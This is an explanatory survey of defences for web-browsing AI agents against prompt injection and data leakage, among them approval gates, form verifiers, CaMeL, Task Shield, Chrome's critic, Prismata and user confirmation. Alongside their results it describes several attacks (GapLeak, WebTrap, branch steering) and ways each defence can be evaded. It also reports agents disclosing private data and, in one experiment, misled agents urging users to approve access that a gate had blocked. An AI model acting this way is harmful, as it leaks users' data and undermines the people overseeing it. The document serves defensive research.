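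The zero in the gate's row follows from its design, because the users' tasks in those runs named nothing for it to approve. A gate that rejected everything would have got the same result. The authorised runs are more informative, and so is a test in which the task named one account and the page contained a request for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested access to the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected the request each time. GPT-5.5 identified the mismatch in all eight runs and sent nothing.

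The gate would be harder to operate outside the laboratory. It recognised authorised tasks by fixed sentence patterns, but real users phrase requests in many ways. If a user asked an agent to complete the setup steps in a guide, the gate would reject even legitimate addresses until the user restated the task to include the address. Each service would also have to recognise when an agent was acting and receive the user's task through a channel that web pages could not alter.

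### Checking a form before it leaves

Defending against GapLeak, an attack that uses forms asking for more than the user supplied, requires checking information as well as actions. Cheong and colleagues propose submission-time verification, which puts a second model between the agent and the website. This verifier, GPT-5.5 in their test, receives the completed form and the summary the user wrote for the task. It uses the form's code to identify required fields, which it always lets through, and clears any optional field whose content does not follow from the summary.

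The researchers tested it with three models in Browser Use on all four GapLeak tasks, with ten runs for each combination.

| Measure | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score, user's own information | 32.4% | 1.2% |
| Disclosure score, other people's information | 43.9% | 1.4% |
| Task completion | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Both disclosure scores fell by more than 96%, partly because the defence and the measurement apply nearly the same rule. The scores count every optional field as unauthorised, and the verifier deletes optional fields that go beyond the summary. Task completion could not fall, because the verifier never changes a required field.

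The exemption for required fields is also the main weakness. GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details in required fields, such as an employer's name in a description of work experience, and the verifier let them pass. The website's operator decides which fields are required, so an operator who knew about the defence could mark a sensitive field as required. The researchers did not test this. A page's scripts can also read a field as soon as the agent fills it in, before the form is submitted.

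Cheong and colleagues compare their method with instructions that restricted which files and fields the agent could use. Task completion fell to 30% under those instructions. They state in their introduction that the agent still disclosed data in 77% of completed tasks, but their detailed results contradict this. The figure may be mislabelled, because 77% matches the share of all runs that either failed or disclosed something.

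The 30% is not directly comparable with the verifier's 65%, because it includes two other agent frameworks, one of which rarely finished a form under any condition. In Browser Use, the instructions eliminated disclosure on the medical form, but on the travel form they made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 so cautious that the models entered placeholders in required fields and completed no bookings.

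Neither approach stopped agents from opening private files and account pages. The verifier only prevents private information from leaving through the form. The information stays in the agent's history, where it could influence later steps.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps outside content away from the model that decides what to do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe its steps:

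1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools. It writes a complete plan, in the form of a short program, before the agent reads anything else.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from outside, a separate model reads the material and returns a value, such as a date or an address. It cannot change the plan.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against security policies before it uses a tool.

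Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to the address on a project's web page. The plan is to read the page, extract the address and send the report. Because the plan already exists, text on the page cannot add a step that deletes the report, but it can still supply a false address, so CaMeL needs the policies in the last step. A policy could forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from a web page. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email would let an agent send the report to anyone.

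CaMeL suits tools that always do the same kind of thing, such as send an email. But a click might buy something, post a comment or reset a password, depending on the element, and the agent can only tell which by reading a page that an attacker may have written on. *Prismata* calls this the web entanglement problem.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner still can't see the screen, but it writes branches for situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice. A model that can see the screen answers questions written into the plan and finds the buttons. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo's simulated email and banking tasks.

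The researchers report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, and a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, the figure was 28%. Users normally want the first attempt to work, so the lower figure is closer to the performance they would get.

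A fixed plan should stop WebTrap, the staged injection that adds a detour over several pages, because no page can add a step. Liu and colleagues did not test this defence against WebTrap. A fixed plan rules out some legitimate tasks, such as doing everything on an online checklist, because the planner cannot know the steps without reading the checklist.

An attacker can also misuse steps in the agent's existing plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it, following its ordinary instructions for such notices. Checks that compared the screenshot with the page's code, or used another model for a second opinion, missed some versions of the attack. The researchers left out CaMeL's security policies because those policies need actions whose meaning is clear in advance.

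### Checking whether a step serves the task

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent read and plan as usual but checks every instruction and tool call against the user's goals. A language model extracts the instructions from each message, including text that tools return, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each goal. If an instruction scores zero on every goal, Task Shield warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. It also blocks tool calls that score zero.

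On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. Completion of the user's task under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%, because the agent wasted less effort on the attacker's instructions. The attacks were the benchmark's fixed texts, which mostly requested something unrelated to the user's task. Task Shield allows any instruction that seems to contribute even slightly to that task, so text that presents a harmful action as the task's next step has a better chance of passing. The last page of Earn-then-Exploit and LoginTrap's false login both do this. The checking model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it directly.

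*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action after Google Chrome's agent chooses it and before the browser performs it. The critic receives the user's goal and a short description of the action, but no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, the agent has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user.

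A page cannot address the critic directly, but the critic has less information, so it may be unable to tell whether a login is a normal part of a booking or a trap. Its judgement also depends on whether the browser or the agent describes the action. In Choi and colleagues' attack with false page data, the agent identified a button as harmless, but clicking it bought a product. A critic would catch this if the browser reported the real button, but not if the critic relied on the agent's description. Parker does not specify which source Chrome uses.

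Google has published no success rates for the critic. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but gives no test results. Parker mentions that Google uses automated attacks internally to measure attack success.

### Limiting what the agent can see and touch

*Prismata* applies least privilege to the parts of a page. For each button, link or field, a model decides whether the user's task needs it. The model receives only the task, the element and the chain of page sections that contain it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision. Another check labels each section by its author: the site's developer, a user, a seller or an outside advertiser. It works from the top of the page down and settles each section's label before examining the contents. Once a heading or an accessibility label such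 as "Customer Reviews" marks a section as user content, nothing inside it can gain more trust.

The software then removes untrusted sections that the task does not need and makes the others read-only. If the two checks disagree about an element, the stricter result applies. Before each action, ordinary code confirms that the agent may use the element.

This works only if attackers rarely control the text around a button. In a sample of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real websites, 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in. In 0.1%, there was no warning in an earlier heading or label.

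The researchers tested Prismata against three kinds of malicious pop-up, using GPT-5.4 mini as the agent's model. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content.

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Task completion under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Task completion without an attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

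Adaptive versions of the three attacks succeeded in 65% to 100% of 20 tasks without Prismata and in none with it, though each attack's true success rate against Prismata could be as high as about 16%. Prismata also blocked the one WASP attack that had succeeded, but a change from 1 in 21 to 0 in 21 is too small to show whether it helped. Prismata raised model costs for 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused many of its decisions.

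Pop-ups are a favourable case for Prismata because few tasks need them, so it can delete them. It offers less protection when the agent has to read untrusted text, since a false review can still influence which product the agent buys. Prismata also assumes that the website is honest, but in GapLeak and Earn-then-Exploit the attacker is the site's operator, who writes the headings and labels that Prismata uses as evidence of trust. Prismata filters only text, so an agent that also receives screenshots would still see what it had removed.

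Chrome limits its agent by website. According to Parker, a component that sees no untrusted content decides which sites are relevant to the task. The agent may read some of these sites and click and type on others. Chrome does not show the agent embedded content from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, and it checks new sites before the agent opens them. It also limits model-written web addresses to known public ones, because an address can carry private data to an attacker.

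These limits are meant to restore some of the separation between sites that an agent otherwise bypasses. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who tested Chrome early in 2026, concluded that a successful injection could still take private content from an embedded page. Limits on whole sites also cannot stop an attack that stays within one site. For example, an injected review could lead the agent to send a message through the shop's own messaging system.

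### Asking the user

Many products leave the final decision to the user. Chrome's agent asks the user before it visits a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank's, and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. The wording is cautious because Chrome can ask about such an action only if it recognises it.

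Asking the user to confirm works best against a single action that is plainly wrong, such as a purchase the user never requested. The user also needs to know what the action is, but Claude in Chrome's confirmation prompt did not show this in Choi and colleagues' attack. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that prompts with so little information leave users "essentially guessing".

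Frequent approval prompts also tire users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people could avoid this burden by setting rules in advance. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually, another relied on a model to review them, and the third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

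The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Among people using rules, 148 of 245 excessive actions (60%) went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of those. Yan's figures imply that about 40% went ahead when people approved every action and about 46% when a model reviewed them. The simulated agent itself produced the excessive actions, and no web page tried to make them look necessary. People might do worse if an attacker's page did try.

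Attacks that proceed in small steps are even harder for a user to catch. Most of WebTrap's steps are clicks from one page to the next, and a browser that asked for approval of every click would be unusable. It would probably ask only when the agent was about to create or send the access token, and the user would see that request without the pages that led to it. Cheong and colleagues point out that with GapLeak, the agent has read the private files and filled in the form before anyone asks for approval. The user is then asked to confirm a form that already looks complete.

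A misled agent can also influence the person supposed to check it. In Hossen's experiment, the gate stopped 53 attempts to approve access to an account. In 49 of these runs, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access themselves. Hossen recommends that the software report the service's decision to the user without relying on the agent's summary.

Another option is for the user to approve the whole plan once, before the agent starts. This reduces the number of approval requests and would let the user see small steps together. A design like CaMeL makes this possible because the plan exists before the agent reads any web page. But the plans in Foerster and colleagues' test averaged 213 lines of code, which few users would read.
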